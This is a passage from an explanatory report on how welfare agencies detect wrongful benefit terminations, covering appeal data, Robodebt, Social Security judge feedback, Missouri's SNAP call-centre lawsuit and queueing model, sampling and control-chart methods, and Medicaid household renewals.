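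These differences reflect the appeal routes more than the quality of the decisions. Asking for another review inside the agency is easier than suing it. People who have waited years for a disability hearing are also likely to be more persistent, and have more help, than families that have just lost their food assistance.

Benefits and Work puts the average wait for an appeal in Britain at about eight months, with well over 100,000 people in the queue. In the year to March 2026, appeals rose by 10% while the number the tribunal closed fell by 14%, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly January to March 2026*. In the United States, the number of people waiting for a Social Security disability hearing peaked at more than one million, and waits at some offices exceeded 1,000 days, according to *An Operational Approach to Eliminating Backlogs in the Social Security Disability Program* (Ray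 and Sklar, 2019). Federal rules set much shorter limits for state-run programmes, generally 60 days for a SNAP appeal and 90 days for Medicaid.

Delays in deciding appeals harm the people waiting and also mean that agencies learn about faults late. If a fault wrongly cuts off 20 people a month and the first ruling arrives after eight months, 160 people will have lost their benefits by then. This spring's overturn rate may mostly reflect decisions made last summer, so an agency that has already fixed a fault can expect to keep losing appeals about it.

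### Fewer appeals can mean better decisions or harder access

People who claim that oversight reduces appeals are treating a fall in appeals as good news. The table below shows the earlier example changed in three ways, with the number of terminations kept at 10,000.

| What changes | Appeals | Overturn rate | Share of terminations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 140 | 36% | 10% |
| Wrongful terminations halve | 120 | 21% | 5% |
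| Everyone becomes half as likely to appeal | 70 | 36% | 10% |
| Only 2% of people wrongly cut off appeal | 110 | 18% | 10% |

Halving wrongful terminations reduces appeals by only 14%, because most appeals come from people whom the agency correctly cut off. Making it harder for everyone to appeal reduces appeals by half. An agency could therefore see little change in appeals after a review programme that prevents many wrongful terminations, and appeals could fall sharply even if its decisions were no more accurate.

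The overturn rate helps distinguish the second row from the third, but not from the fourth. In the fourth row, an obstacle such as a confusing form mainly discourages people with valid cases from appealing. Appeals and the overturn rate both fall, just as they would if decisions had improved.

The surest way to tell these cases apart is to re-decide a random sample of terminations, including those that nobody appealed. An agency can also look at evidence that is easier to collect. If many people who lose a benefit reapply and are eligible again within weeks, the original terminations may have been wrong. A rise in the share of appeals that officials reject as late or incomplete suggests that something is making it harder to appeal. If appeals fall suddenly after the agency changes its appeal form, the new form is probably a bigger cause than any change in its decisions.

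A rise in appeals is just as ambiguous. In Britain, appeals in April to June 2026 were 55% higher than a year earlier, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly April to June 2026*. The share of hearings that claimants won had barely changed over the previous two quarters, from 58% (*Tribunal Statistics Quarterly October to December 2025*) to 60%. These figures would fit a department making more decisions of the same quality, or claimants becoming more willing to challenge them, but they don't rule out a fall in quality.

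### Britain's compulsory second look

Since 2013, most people who dispute a decision by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions have had to ask the department to reconsider it before they can appeal to a tribunal. Appeals fell steeply after this requirement, known as mandatory reconsideration, took effect.

Some of that fall must have come from officials correcting mistakes early, as intended, and some probably came from people giving up after a second refusal. The department was also carrying out fewer of the medical assessments that lead to many disputes, so there were fewer decisions to appeal. The number of appeals doesn't show how much each of these causes contributed.

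Officials may also not have reconsidered decisions with an open mind. In 2017 it emerged that the department had a performance measure of upholding 80% of original decisions at reconsideration, which it later dropped. Such a measure gives officials a reason to uphold doubtful decisions, much as the veterans' Board had a reason to record few errors.

From 2019 the department gave staff more time at this stage to phone claimants and ask for missing evidence. A woman whose form says she can cook might explain on the phone that she can heat soup but drops heavy pans. The official can then change the award without a tribunal.

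Appeals fell over the next two years, but this is weak evidence that the calls worked. The pandemic began in early 2020 and disrupted assessments and reviews of existing awards, leaving fewer decisions to dispute. To isolate the effect of the calls, the department would have had to phone a randomly chosen half of the claimants and compare how many in each half later appealed.

In *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), the law reform charity JUSTICE found that the department did not appear to have a system for working out why tribunals so often overturned its decisions and making changes as a result. The department may have had processes that outsiders couldn't see. JUSTICE also found a significant gap between the department's policies and what claimants experienced.

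The department has often attributed its losses to new evidence, particularly what claimants tell the tribunal in person. This is a reasonable defence of the original decision-maker, who couldn't weigh evidence she never had. It also supports the policy of phoning claimants earlier. But if tribunals keep hearing the same kind of new evidence, the department is probably failing to ask for it. Phoning one claimant may settle her case without anyone noticing that a question on the form misleads thousands of others. In early 2026, claimants were still winning 60% of hearings, mostly about decisions the department had already considered twice.

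### Robodebt and the rulings nobody used

Tribunal members identified the central fault in Australia's Robodebt scheme years before the government stopped it. The scheme began as a pilot in 2015, expanded with an online platform in September 2016 and ended in June 2020, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. The software spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's fortnights and issued a debt notice if the result exceeded what she had reported while on benefits. The Australian tax year starts in July, so someone who honestly claimed benefits from July to December and then worked from January to June could appear to owe money, much as truthful claimants in Michigan appeared to have committed fraud.

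People could challenge these debts before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Terry Carney, who had served there for almost 40 years, repeatedly ruled that the government could not legally enforce them. According to his testimony, reported in The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023), he found that averaging was not strong enough evidence of a debt and that recipients did not have to produce old pay slips to disprove one. By 2017, the tribunal had clearly explained the fault to the Department of Human Services.

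The department kept averaging incomes but did not appeal against this reasoning. If it thought Carney was wrong, it could have asked the tribunal's second tier to review the case and then, on a question of law, gone to the Federal Court, whose ruling would have bound it. Carney testified that the department had usually appealed quickly when a ruling threatened a major policy, but it never appealed a ruling that one of these debts was unlawful.

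The first-tier rulings decided individual debt cases but did not stop the practice that produced the debts. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and kept averaging income.

The tribunal held first-tier hearings in private and didn't publish the decisions, so later claimants couldn't see which arguments had succeeded. An appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public. The commission found that, because there were no such appeals, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, avoided bad publicity. This secrecy explains how the scheme survived so many defeats, but it doesn't by itself prove that officials chose not to appeal in order to hide them.

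The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the person in charge of internal reviews had not read the key 2017 ruling. She told the commission that her branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, or about 33 per person. Her staff had other work, but they didn't need to read every decision. If whoever handled each case had marked the decisions that questioned the legality of a debt, she could have read only those.

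The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) sought to prevent a repeat by recommending that the benefits agency identify first-tier rulings that raise significant legal or policy questions and report them to senior officials. It said the policy department should have a similar system that reaches its most senior official, and the tribunal should publish important first-tier decisions on social security. It also recommended reviving the Administrative Review Council, which had advised on how government decisions are reviewed, or creating a similar body.

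The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, in its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. A 2024 law replaced the old tribunal with a new one, and the revived Administrative Review Council has published its *Social Security Issues Paper*. These reforms should make it harder for senior officials to miss a ruling or keep it from public view. They offer less protection against officials who know about a ruling and decide to carry on anyway, so the recommendations also included training and a duty to pay proper regard to tribunal decisions.

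### Feedback to Social Security judges

The US Social Security Appeals Council made a more serious attempt to learn from appeals. Its members had noticed for years that they kept sending cases back to judges for the same reasons. A judge would correct a returned case, then make the same mistake in the next one. The Council suspected that judges needed specific feedback, but had only anecdotes about which errors were common.

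In March 2008 the Council introduced software that made staff record their analysis of each case as answers to set questions. Ray and Lubbers explain that the Council had mapped disability policy as a decision tree with about 2,000 possible outcomes, so that reviewers could find the step where a judge had gone wrong. The system eventually contained more than 500 questions, though each case needed only some of them. A year after the launch, the Council also began recording the reasons federal courts gave for sending cases back.

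By 2012 the Council had identified about 170 types of error and was preparing short training modules for them. For example, a judge who repeatedly failed to explain why she had rejected a doctor's opinion could be trained on that point instead of getting a general lecture. If nearly all judges made the same mistake, the Council took this as a sign that the policy was unclear. Under the Social Security Administration's *Appeals Council Feedback Initiative* (2023), judges can also report the Council's remand orders when they apply policy inconsistently.

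The Council partly dealt with selection bias by reviewing random samples of 3,500 to 7,100 unappealed cases a year, but in most of these the judge had awarded benefits. In 2015 the Council still only hoped to start randomly reviewing unappealed denials, so it had no comparable estimate of how many people had wrongly lost their cases and not appealed.

Ray and Lubbers describe the results as impressive. The table gives their main figures, rounded, by fiscal year.

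| Measure | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to the Council, as a share of eligible cases | 39% | 45% | 39% | 38% | 37% |
| Cases the Council sent back, as a share of those it closed | 22% | 21% | 19% | 17% | 14% |
| Appeals to court, as a share of eligible cases | 16% | 15% | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| Cases the courts sent back, compared with new court cases | 50% | 44% | 40% | 37% | 47% |

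Most of these measures improved, but there was no comparison group of judges without feedback. Other changes during these years, such as new limits on some judges' caseloads, could explain part of the improvement. Gerald Ray also helped to run the programme that he and Jeffrey Lubbers assessed.

The fall in the Council's own remands is the weakest evidence, because the Council decides which cases to send back. Its remand rate would fall if judges improved or if reviewers became less demanding. Between fiscal 2011 and 2013, the number of requests the Council handled per employee rose from about 100 to 146. Ray and Lubbers attribute the increase to better working methods, but hurried reviewers might also have missed more errors.

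Federal judges had no stake in the programme, so their remands are a better test. The remand rate fell by a quarter in three years, then rose most of the way back in 2014. The lasting improvement is much smaller on this measure than on the Council's own. One bad year doesn't prove that the feedback had failed, especially since the rate compares remands with new lawsuits, and courts often decide cases in a later year than they were filed.

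It is also unclear from the Council's coded reasons which errors the feedback reduced. Inadequate assessment of a claimant's mental limitations was the most common reason for a remand throughout these years, and its share of all reasons rose from 6.3% in fiscal 2010 to 8.7% in 2014. The Council was sending back fewer cases by then, so the larger share doesn't mean that the error became more common. But if reviewers cited about the same number of reasons per case, it was nearly as common in 2014 as in 2010. By 2024 its share had fallen to 2.5%, but the Council's list of reasons had also changed considerably.

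The analysts also found that some people who should have received disability benefits were having their cases dismissed on procedural grounds, according to Ray and Sklar, both former senior officials at the agency. Most were too impaired to keep up with the procedure. The analysts built a statistical model to find these cases so that the agency could pay the benefits. Ray and Sklar don't say how many people the model helped, but it shows that an agency can search for wrongful procedural denials without waiting for each person to complain.

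The work depended heavily on a few people. Personnel staff wouldn't let the appeals office hire data scientists, so Ray and Sklar's colleagues borrowed some from elsewhere in the agency and hired lawyers who also had data science degrees. The agency created a central analytics unit in 2015, but it disbanded the original team after the two men left their posts.

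## How wrong decisions load call centres, and what call data reveal

Someone who loses a benefit can phone the agency the day the notice arrives, months before a hearing officer would rule on her appeal. If she is calling because the agency misread her pay slip, her call is failure demand, meaning contact caused by an organisation's failure to do something or to do it correctly. Better decisions should therefore reduce calls. The size of the reduction depends on how many calls are failure demand and on what people do when they can't get through.

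Failure demand can account for most of the calls to a public helpline. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, estimated that 72% of the calls it received in 2023–24 were failure demand, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC customer service* (2024). That figure includes calls about delays, so it is not the share that wrong decisions caused, and a benefits agency may have a different mix. In 2022–23, callers spent 7 million hours waiting to speak to an HMRC adviser, more than twice as long as three years earlier and about one and a half times as long as advisers spent on their calls.

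When people must speak to the agency before it will pay them, a congested phone line can also cause wrong decisions, as it did in Missouri.

### Missouri's interview line

SNAP applicants must complete an interview. Missouri's Department of Social Services has federal permission not to schedule these interviews, so it tells applicants to phone its call centre within five days. If an applicant hasn't completed an interview within 30 days of applying, the department automatically denies the application, no matter how often she has tried to complete one. People renewing their benefits generally need an interview too, and can lose their food assistance in the same way.

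Mary Holmes phoned three times in January 2022 to ask for an application, and nobody answered. She paid a relative to drive her to a state office, where she handed in the form and asked for an interview that day, but staff refused. Over the next month she called at least eleven times and repeatedly spent more than two hours on hold without reaching anyone. In February the state denied her application because she had not completed an interview. Denise Davis had a similar experience later that year, and the phone system also cut her off after more than two hours on hold. Judge Shepherd (2026), in *Holmes v. Bax*, records that the state interviewed and approved both women after they went to court.

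A reviewer who saw only the case file would probably have confirmed these denials, as in the case of the Indiana woman who missed her interview because she was in hospital. The reviewer would also have needed the phone records to see the problem.

Around half of Missouri's SNAP denials were for failure to complete an interview, according to The Community Voice's *Missouri social services violates food assistance law* (2024). Callers to the interview line waited more than an hour on average in late 2023. Some people denied may never have called, and others may have been ineligible, so the share wrongly denied is unknown.

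### The ruling, and what remains of it

In *Holmes v. Knodell*, Holmes and others sued Robert Knodell, then the department's director. In May 2024 a federal district judge, Harpool, ruled for them, finding that the department had violated federal SNAP law, disability law and the constitutional right to due process. Daw and colleagues believe this was the first time a court had found that a call centre violated due process. They contrast it with *Barry v. Lyon*, in which a state had added an automated data match that imposed an extra condition for SNAP. That state could solve the problem by removing the match. In Missouri, whether an eligible person got an interview depended on how many other people were calling and how many staff were answering, so there was no faulty rule to remove.

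A year later, Harpool found no significant improvement (KCUR, 2025). In March 2025, the average wait on the interview line was 49 minutes and 37 seconds, and the phone system turned away 50,488 calls. The National Center for Law and Economic Justice, which represents the people suing the state, published these figures in *Federal Court Orders Missouri to Take Remedial Action to Improve SNAP Program*, but took them from the department's own reports to the court.

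Harpool then required the department to ensure that 90% of callers waited no more than 20 minutes and to reject no more than 20% of all applications for failure to interview. It also had to stop denying people who had made reasonable attempts to complete the interview.

By September 2025, 37% of denials were solely for a missed interview, according to the National Center for Law and Economic Justice's *SNAP Advocates Defend Victories in Lawsuit Over Missouri SNAP Dysfunction* (2025). That is down from about half, but it can't be compared directly with the 20% target, which is a share of all applications. If the state denied 500 of every 1,000 applications, for example, 37% of the denials would be 185, or 18.5% of all applications, and the department would have met the target.

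In August 2026 a federal appeals court removed the targets. It upheld the ruling that Missouri had violated Holmes's and Davis's right to due process, but reversed the ruling under the SNAP statute because the provisions at issue don't give individuals a right to sue. On due process, the court held that a hearing after a denial is inadequate when the benefit pays for essential food, rejecting the state's argument that applicants could ask for one then.

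The court also faulted Harpool for not considering whether the plaintiffs had an adequate legal remedy without an injunction, and for ordering changes for every SNAP applicant in the state when only a few individuals were entitled to sue. Shepherd sent the case back for him to reconsider. The decision left Missouri with a finding that it had acted unconstitutionally, but no court-ordered limit on waiting times or missed-interview denials.

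Missed paperwork still causes most case closures in the programme. In KBIA's *Missouri sees a decline in SNAP users, despite rising food prices* (2026), a department spokesperson said roughly 66% happened because someone had not returned a mid-year form or completed their annual renewal. Only 6.5% of closures between July 2025 and October 2026 were for excess income. These figures don't show how many people tried to get help by phone before their cases closed.

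FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia stroke survivor cut off from food stamps* describes Elaine Edwards Lowe, who says she submitted her renewal paperwork on time but lost her benefits for not completing an interview. Staff at her local office told her to wait at home for a call, and she says the calls kept disconnecting. Georgia acknowledged a staff shortage and more than 4,100 overdue renewals.

### A model in which callers come back

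To estimate how many staff Missouri needed, Daw and colleagues modelled the call centres using daily records from the lawsuit. In the model, new callers wait until an agent answers or they give up. Those who give up call back within hours (a short redial), call back days later (a long redial), or never call again.

An answered call doesn't always settle the matter. The agent may need a document that the caller has to find before ringing again, so the model groups her with people who redial after a long delay. Most callers who receive benefits eventually phone again to renew them. The centre's load therefore includes new callers, people who gave up earlier, people whose last call didn't settle their case and people renewing.

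Erlang-A, the standard formula for staffing a call centre, allows for callers who give up but assumes that they never call back. In the formula, each person who hangs up therefore shortens the queue for everyone else. The assumption may be reasonable for a shop whose customers can buy elsewhere, but people who need an interview to get food assistance have no alternative, so many of them will call again.

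Suppose 1,000 fresh callers ring each day, every answered call settles the matter and nobody has to renew. A manager willing to let 10% of callers give up hires enough agents to answer 900 calls. If the callers who give up never call back, she meets her target. If 60% of them do call back, the volume builds up until the centre receives 1,150 calls a day, made up of 1,000 fresh calls and 150 redials. Agents still answer 900, so 250 callers give up, which is 22% instead of 10%.

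The table gives the main figures for the four centres. The last two columns show how many staff each method would need to keep the average wait below one minute.

| Centre | Staff | Calls a day | Estimated fresh callers a day | Average wait, minutes | Staff needed if callers return | Staff needed under Erlang-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5 | 228 | 145 | 4.4 | 52 | 13 |
| 2 | 52 | 2,932 | 623 | 38.8 | 194 | 125 |
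| 3 | 72 | 2,397 | 700 | 45.5 | 217 | 203 |
| 4 | 51 | 712 | 165 | 1.8 | 58 | 58 |

At centre 2, Erlang-A would leave the state 69 agents short, with 125 instead of the 194 needed in the model. At the centre's average of about 22 minutes a call, 125 agents could answer roughly 3,080 calls a day, slightly more than the centre receives now, and 194 could answer about 4,780. Part of the extra capacity would be needed for renewals, because in the model people who now give up would get benefits instead and later phone again to renew.

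Daw and colleagues assume that people renew every six months, but Shepherd describes renewal in Missouri as typically annual. If interviews are only annual, the figure of 194 may be too high.

The estimate for centre 1 is less credible. Its 228 daily calls take about 21 minutes each, which is enough work for nine people over a nine-hour day, so it's hard to see why the centre would need 52. The staffing records may include people who spent much of their time on other work. The figures for centre 2 are more consistent. Its 52 agents could have answered about 1,280 calls a day at their usual pace, and they answered about 1,230 on average.

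The records don't identify redials, so the number of fresh callers is also an estimate. The researchers tried a range of assumptions about how often people give up and call back, then chose the number of fresh callers that best reproduced the recorded waits. At centre 2, the resulting estimate is close to the average wait across all callers. It is much less accurate for people who reached an agent, with a typical error of 27 minutes against a recorded average wait of nearly two hours.

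### How many callers an overloaded centre loses

When more people call than the agents can serve, the model gives a simple expression for the number who give up for good each day:

callers lost = λ − γcμ₊/(γ + δ_B)

Here λ is the number of fresh callers a day, c is the number of agents and μ₊ is the number of successful calls each agent completes a day. People on benefits phone to renew at rate δ_B and leave the programme without calling again at rate γ.

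The centre completes cμ₊ successful calls each day. People who are already enrolled also need to renew, so only a share of these calls, γ/(γ + δ_B), goes to newcomers. If 50 agents each complete ten successful calls a day, the centre completes 500. If one in five of those goes to a newcomer, 100 newcomers get through each day. If 300 newcomers start calling each day, the other 200 eventually give up.

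If staffing and everything else stay the same, an extra fresh caller raises λ by one and leaves the rest of the expression unchanged, so the centre loses one more caller. The person who gives up may not be the extra caller, who can get through and take an agent's time from someone else.

The extra caller also adds more than one call. People who give up can do so permanently (at a rate of θ_A), redial soon (θ_S) or redial later (θ_L). The model's equations imply that each extra fresh caller adds this many calls:

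1 + (θ_S + θ_L)/θ_A

Daw and colleagues illustrate their results with values of 4, 3 and 3, which mean that 40% of the people who give up never call back. With these values, an extra fresh caller adds 2.5 calls. This is one divided by the share who never call back, so it would be five calls if that share were 20% and two if it were 50%. The values are not measurements, so 2.5 is not a known figure for Missouri.

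The expression also doesn't give the number of missed-interview denials directly. Someone who redials for 30 days without getting through is still denied, but the model doesn't count her as lost. The researchers therefore treat the number of lost callers as a lower bound on procedural denials.

### Applying the model to wrongful terminations

The model doesn't include wrongful terminations, but people who call because an agency has wrongly cut them off can join the same queue as other callers. If they behave like the callers in the model, avoiding a wrongful termination could prevent several calls.

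In the earlier example of 10,000 closures, reviewers spared 340 people a wrongful termination. Suppose half of them, 170 people, would otherwise have phoned. At an overloaded centre with the illustrative values, the review would prevent 425 calls, and 170 fewer callers would give up for good. At a centre with enough staff, nearly everyone would get through on the first attempt, so the review would prevent only about 170 calls and any follow-ups. Preventing errors would therefore help most at the most overloaded centres.

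By the same arithmetic, a review programme can also increase total calls. If reviewers ask 400 other households for more documents and half of them phone with questions, the overloaded centre receives 500 extra calls. That is more than the 425 the programme prevented, even if every request was justified.

An agency can also cause congestion by moving experienced staff from the phones to case review. With 194 agents, nearly all of centre 2's 623 fresh callers would get through each day, or about three per agent. The number of lost callers falls linearly as staffing rises, so moving ten agents to review would lose about 30 more callers a day. The size of this increase depends on the model's assumption about renewals, but the move would increase lost calls under any such assumption.

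These calculations assume that people who have just lost a benefit are as likely to redial as people waiting for an interview. Those who have lost a benefit may be more persistent, because they need it to buy food, or they may go to a legal aid office instead. An agency could measure this by linking calls to case records.

### Shorter calls and easier interviews

Shortening calls can also relieve an overloaded centre. In the model, halving the length of calls has the same effect as doubling the number of agents. Centre 2 has about a quarter of the staff it would need for short waits, so without more people it would have to cut calls by 75%, from 22 minutes to less than six. Daw and colleagues estimate that with 50 more staff, halving call times would be enough.

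Even an 11-minute call may be too short to work through a complicated household's income and expenses. If agents rush and make mistakes, some callers will have to ring back, which uses up some of the time saved. An agency could instead try to settle more cases in a single call, for example by telling people beforehand which documents they will need.

Less frequent renewals would also reduce call-centre load, though this may require a change in federal policy. In Medicaid, however, many adults will have to renew their coverage twice as often from January. Some of Missouri's call centres handle both Medicaid and SNAP, so the extra Medicaid calls could make it harder for SNAP applicants to get an interview, even with no change to SNAP itself.

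Another approach is to make the interview easier to complete. *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials* (Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment in Los Angeles that gave SNAP applicants flexible interviews they could start themselves, instead of waiting for the agency to call. About 30% of denials there were procedural in 2018–19. According to Daw and colleagues, on-demand interviews increased approvals by 6% and long-term participation by 2%.

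The change tested in this experiment helped people finish a required step, but it didn't give caseworkers a second chance to check decisions. The result supports the idea that some procedural denials fall on eligible people who would have stayed in the programme with better access. It doesn't show how many calls the agency avoided, and answered calls may well rise if more people complete an interview.

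Missouri's interviews were also on demand, at least officially. Letting people call when it suits them can prevent missed appointments, but a state that copied the Los Angeles approach without enough agents to answer could leave callers on hold for hours instead.

Two other studies suggest that reminders and interview timing matter. In Boulder County, Colorado, Kim, Herd and colleagues compared text messages about flexible interviews with reminders sent by post. People who got the texts completed their interviews earlier and were 10% more likely to complete them. Homonoff and Somerville found that when an agency scheduled renewal interviews later, leaving people less time to reschedule, fewer people renewed, and some of those who failed to renew were still eligible.

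### Calls as an early warning

Call records could reveal a fault long before appeals do. Suppose a software update makes the system ignore some people's disabilities and wrongly closes 20 of an agency's 10,000 cases that month. If 5% of those people appeal, the agency receives one appeal, which may take months to decide. If half of the 20 phone when their notices arrive, agents hear from ten people within days.

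Ten extra calls won't be visible in the total, so an analyst would have to look for something more specific. At centre 2, the standard deviation of daily calls was about 2,600, nearly as large as the usual daily volume. Mondays were also busier than Fridays.

One source of call data is the reason code, which an agent selects to record why someone called. If one caller a month normally reports that her disability is missing from her record, ten such calls in a week should prompt someone to check the case files. A broad code such as "question about closure" would hide the pattern, as "special case processing" did for Social Security managers. Agents may also lack time to choose the right code when hundreds of people are waiting.

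Repeat calls can point to a problem if the phone system links them to a case. Someone who calls once may only want to know when her benefits end. If she calls three times in a week about the same closure, it is more likely that something has gone wrong or that nobody has given her a clear answer. Analysts should count people as well as calls, because ten people who each call five times could otherwise be mistaken for 50 people.

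The agency can also compare calls with the notices it has just sent. Suppose that eight of every 100 people who receive a closure notice usually phone within ten days, but after a software update 20 do. The update may have caused wrongful closures, or it may have removed a sentence that made the notice easy to understand. Staff could check a random sample of the new closures to find out which. If the rate has risen only for people whose income data came from one source, staff should begin with that source.

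An increase in calls can lead to another increase later without any new fault. In Missouri's records, Daw and colleagues found that the number of calls each day was related to the number one or two days earlier and about seven to nine days earlier. This is consistent with some people trying again soon and others needing a week to find a document, but the records don't identify callers. An analyst who sees calls rise again the following week would need to check whether the same people are calling before concluding that another batch of decisions is wrong.

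Clear warnings in call data help only if someone acts on them. Missouri's daily reports from 2021 to 2023 recorded how many people called, how many got through and how long they waited. At centres 2 and 3, more than half the calls ended before an agent answered. According to KCUR, the state had known about the problems for years.

### What call data miss

When callers hang up before reaching an agent, the agency has no record of why they called. At centre 2, agents answered only about 1,230 calls a day, so they could not have assigned reason codes to even half of the calls. An agency therefore learns less about the causes of congestion as it gets worse. The callers who get through may also be unusual, since they include people who can spend two hours on hold without missing work or running out of phone credit.

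Phone menus can exclude people before they enter the queue. Andrew Dallas, another plaintiff in the Missouri lawsuit, has epilepsy and called about ten times for help with his renewal form. According to Shepherd, long waits and the language prompts in the main menu kept him from reaching anyone. In Georgia, where the agency was supposed to call Edwards Lowe, a failed interview attempt might not appear in the records of incoming calls.

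Published call figures can also be ambiguous. The National Center for Law and Economic Justice describes 15,896 of Missouri's calls in March 2025 as "customer disconnects", which suggests that callers hung up. KCUR reports that nearly 16,000 calls on the general line ended automatically. If callers are hanging up, the agency needs to shorten the wait, but if the system is cutting them off, the agency may also need to change a setting or add capacity.

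Average waits can mislead for a similar reason. At centre 2 the average was 39 minutes across all callers but 118 minutes for those who reached an agent, because the many people who gave up early lowered the overall figure. An agency that leaves out calls its system turns away could even meet a waiting-time target by turning away more of them.

Policy changes also affect how many people call. On 1 October 2026, Missouri began asking SNAP households for documents such as rent receipts, childcare receipts and bank statements when they apply or renew (KCUR, *Missourians now have more paperwork to qualify for SNAP benefits*, 2026). Before that, people could state their expenses without documents. SNAP payments also changed that day with the annual cost-of-living adjustment. Either change could have caused a rise in calls that week, even if the state had made every decision correctly. To detect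 a software fault at such a time, an analyst would have to compare households that faced the same policy changes but whose cases went through different parts of the system.

A fall in calls is as ambiguous as a fall in appeals, and it can also mean that fewer people are receiving benefits and needing to renew. Repeat calls can increase after an agency hires more call-centre staff, because more people get through and some of them learn that they need to send another document and call back.

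An agency could fill some of these gaps by calling back a random sample of people who hung up and asking why they had called. It could also check its phone records before denying anyone benefits for a missed interview. In Mary Holmes's case, that check might have revealed her eleven attempts, and someone could have called her back to do the interview.

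## How system faults are found, stopped and repaired

Correcting one person's case leaves a system fault in place for everyone else. If Missouri had called Mary Holmes back, she would have had her interview, but the state would have gone on automatically denying other applicants who couldn't get through.

On the same day in January 2019, Tennessee's new software put two disabled people, Michael Hill and Kerry Vaughn, in the wrong Medicaid category, then wrongly found that their incomes were too high. They appealed separately, and each waited about eleven months for the state to correct the category, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024).

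### From detection to a tested repair

Suppose a software update leaves out a childcare deduction, and the agency wrongly closes 200 cases a month. Someone first has to notice that several closures have the same cause. The agency should then pause closures that depend on the deduction, even before the code is fixed. If the repair takes three months and those closures continue, another 600 families lose their benefits.

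A pause on terminations has to cover every way a system fault can end a benefit. In Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, officials paused cancellations under one section of the law while automatic cancellations continued under another.

Next, staff search the agency's records for every family with childcare costs whose case was closed since the update. This will find people who never complained. The agency restores their benefits from the date it stopped them and tells them what happened, since some will have unpaid bills or have given up looking for help.

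Programmers then correct the rule and run the new version on past cases. Suppose the agency has closed 10,000 cases since the update, and the corrected software finds 600 of them eligible. Staff should check some of the 600, in case the new code accepts ineligible people, and some of the other 9,400, in case it still rejects eligible ones. Appeals that claimants have won are useful test cases because someone has already worked out the right answer.

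Rerunning old cases doesn't help if the fault is in the data. If a man's disability is missing from his record, the corrected software will read the same record and close his case again. Staff first have to reload the information from its original source.

### How many cases reviewers must check

A random sample of closures can reveal a fault that nobody has complained about. Let f be the share of terminations that carry the fault, and s the probability that a reviewer who sees one recognises it. Each sampled case then has a probability of fs of exposing the fault. All n cases in the sample fail to expose it with probability (1 − fs)ⁿ, so:

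probability of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − fs)ⁿ

If a fault affects 2% of terminations and reviewers always recognise it, checking a sample of 150 gives them a 95% chance of finding at least one example. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance falls to 78%, and they need to check about 300 cases to get back to 95%. In general, a 95% chance requires about 3 ÷ fs cases, where f is the share of terminations affected and s is the chance that a reviewer recognises the fault in an affected case. A fault that affects one termination in 500 would therefore require a sample of about 1,500, or 3,000 if reviewers miss it half the time.

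Finding one example of a fault may not be enough, because a reviewer could correct it as an isolated mistake. The chance of finding at least two in a sample of 150 is 80% if reviewers catch every example and 44% if they miss half.

The formula also assumes that reviewers miss faults independently. If they all follow the same mistaken policy, as Michigan's staff did with the averaged wages in MiDAS, s is zero and even a very large sample will not reveal the fault.

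Sampling within a group that is likely to be affected can save much work. Suppose a fault affects one termination in 500 overall, but one in ten among people who used to receive a disability benefit. A random sample of 30 terminations from that group has a 96% chance of including at least one faulty termination.

The same arithmetic limits what an agency can conclude when a sample contains no errors. If staff check 150 of the 9,400 closures that the corrected software left unchanged and find nothing wrong, the error rate is probably below 2%, but 2% would still be 188 families whose cases were wrongly closed.

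### Setting a pause limit in advance

Sampling takes staff time, but an agency can count closures with almost no effort. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, plots the weekly count against its usual average and a limit it should rarely cross by chance.

Suppose 400 children in one region come up for renewal each week, and normally about 20 of them lose coverage. Chance alone gives that number a standard deviation of about 4.4. If the limit is three standard deviations above the average, the alarm sounds when 34 or more children lose coverage in a week. If it is two standard deviations above, the alarm sounds at 29 or more. The table compares these limits for a state with 50 such regions, and for a fault that raises the weekly average in one region from 20 to 36.

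| Alarm sounds at | False alarms a year, all 50 regions | Chance of catching the fault in its first week |
|---|---|---|
| 29 closures | about 80 | about 90% |
| 34 closures | about 5 | about 67% |

The agency can decide beforehand that crossing the limit automatically pauses closures in that region until staff have checked a sample of files. Otherwise, managers who are behind on renewals have a reason to explain away a week over the limit.

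In a false alarm, most of the children whose closures the agency pauses may no longer qualify, so it pays for coverage it doesn't owe while staff look for a fault that doesn't exist. After several false alarms, staff may also stop looking carefully. One compromise is to check some files at 29 closures and pause closures at 34.

These figures are calculated as if each child's result were independent. Brothers and sisters often lose coverage together, so real counts will vary more. An agency should therefore base its limits on how much its weekly counts have varied in the past.

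A more serious weakness of control charts is that they detect only changes. If a fault has been there since the software's first day, the average already includes the people it harmed. To find a fault like that, staff have to test the software against the law, for example by entering details of an invented family whose correct result they know.

### Medicaid renewals by household

A test of this kind could have exposed the fault in many states' systems, which ran automatic renewals by household instead of by person when Medicaid terminations resumed in April 2023.

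A mother and two children might have an income of 180% of the federal poverty level. The median limit for children is 255%, while most states set the limit for adults like her at or below 133%. If wage data confirm the family's income, a typical state must renew the children's coverage automatically and may ask only for information relevant to the mother's eligibility. The faulty systems instead sent a form covering the whole household and, if nobody returned it, ended the children's coverage as well as the mother's.

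The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, wrote to every state about this on 30 August, five months after terminations resumed. CMS's *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023) told states to test their renewal software and report back by 13 September. Any state with the fault had to pause procedural terminations for the people at risk, restore coverage to those it had already cut off, and repair its system.

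States had to restore coverage back to the date of termination and explain how people could get unpaid medical bills covered. A state that couldn't quickly work out which family members the fault had affected had to reinstate the whole household. This rule would restore coverage to some adults who no longer qualified, but it meant eligible children didn't have to wait while staff checked the files.

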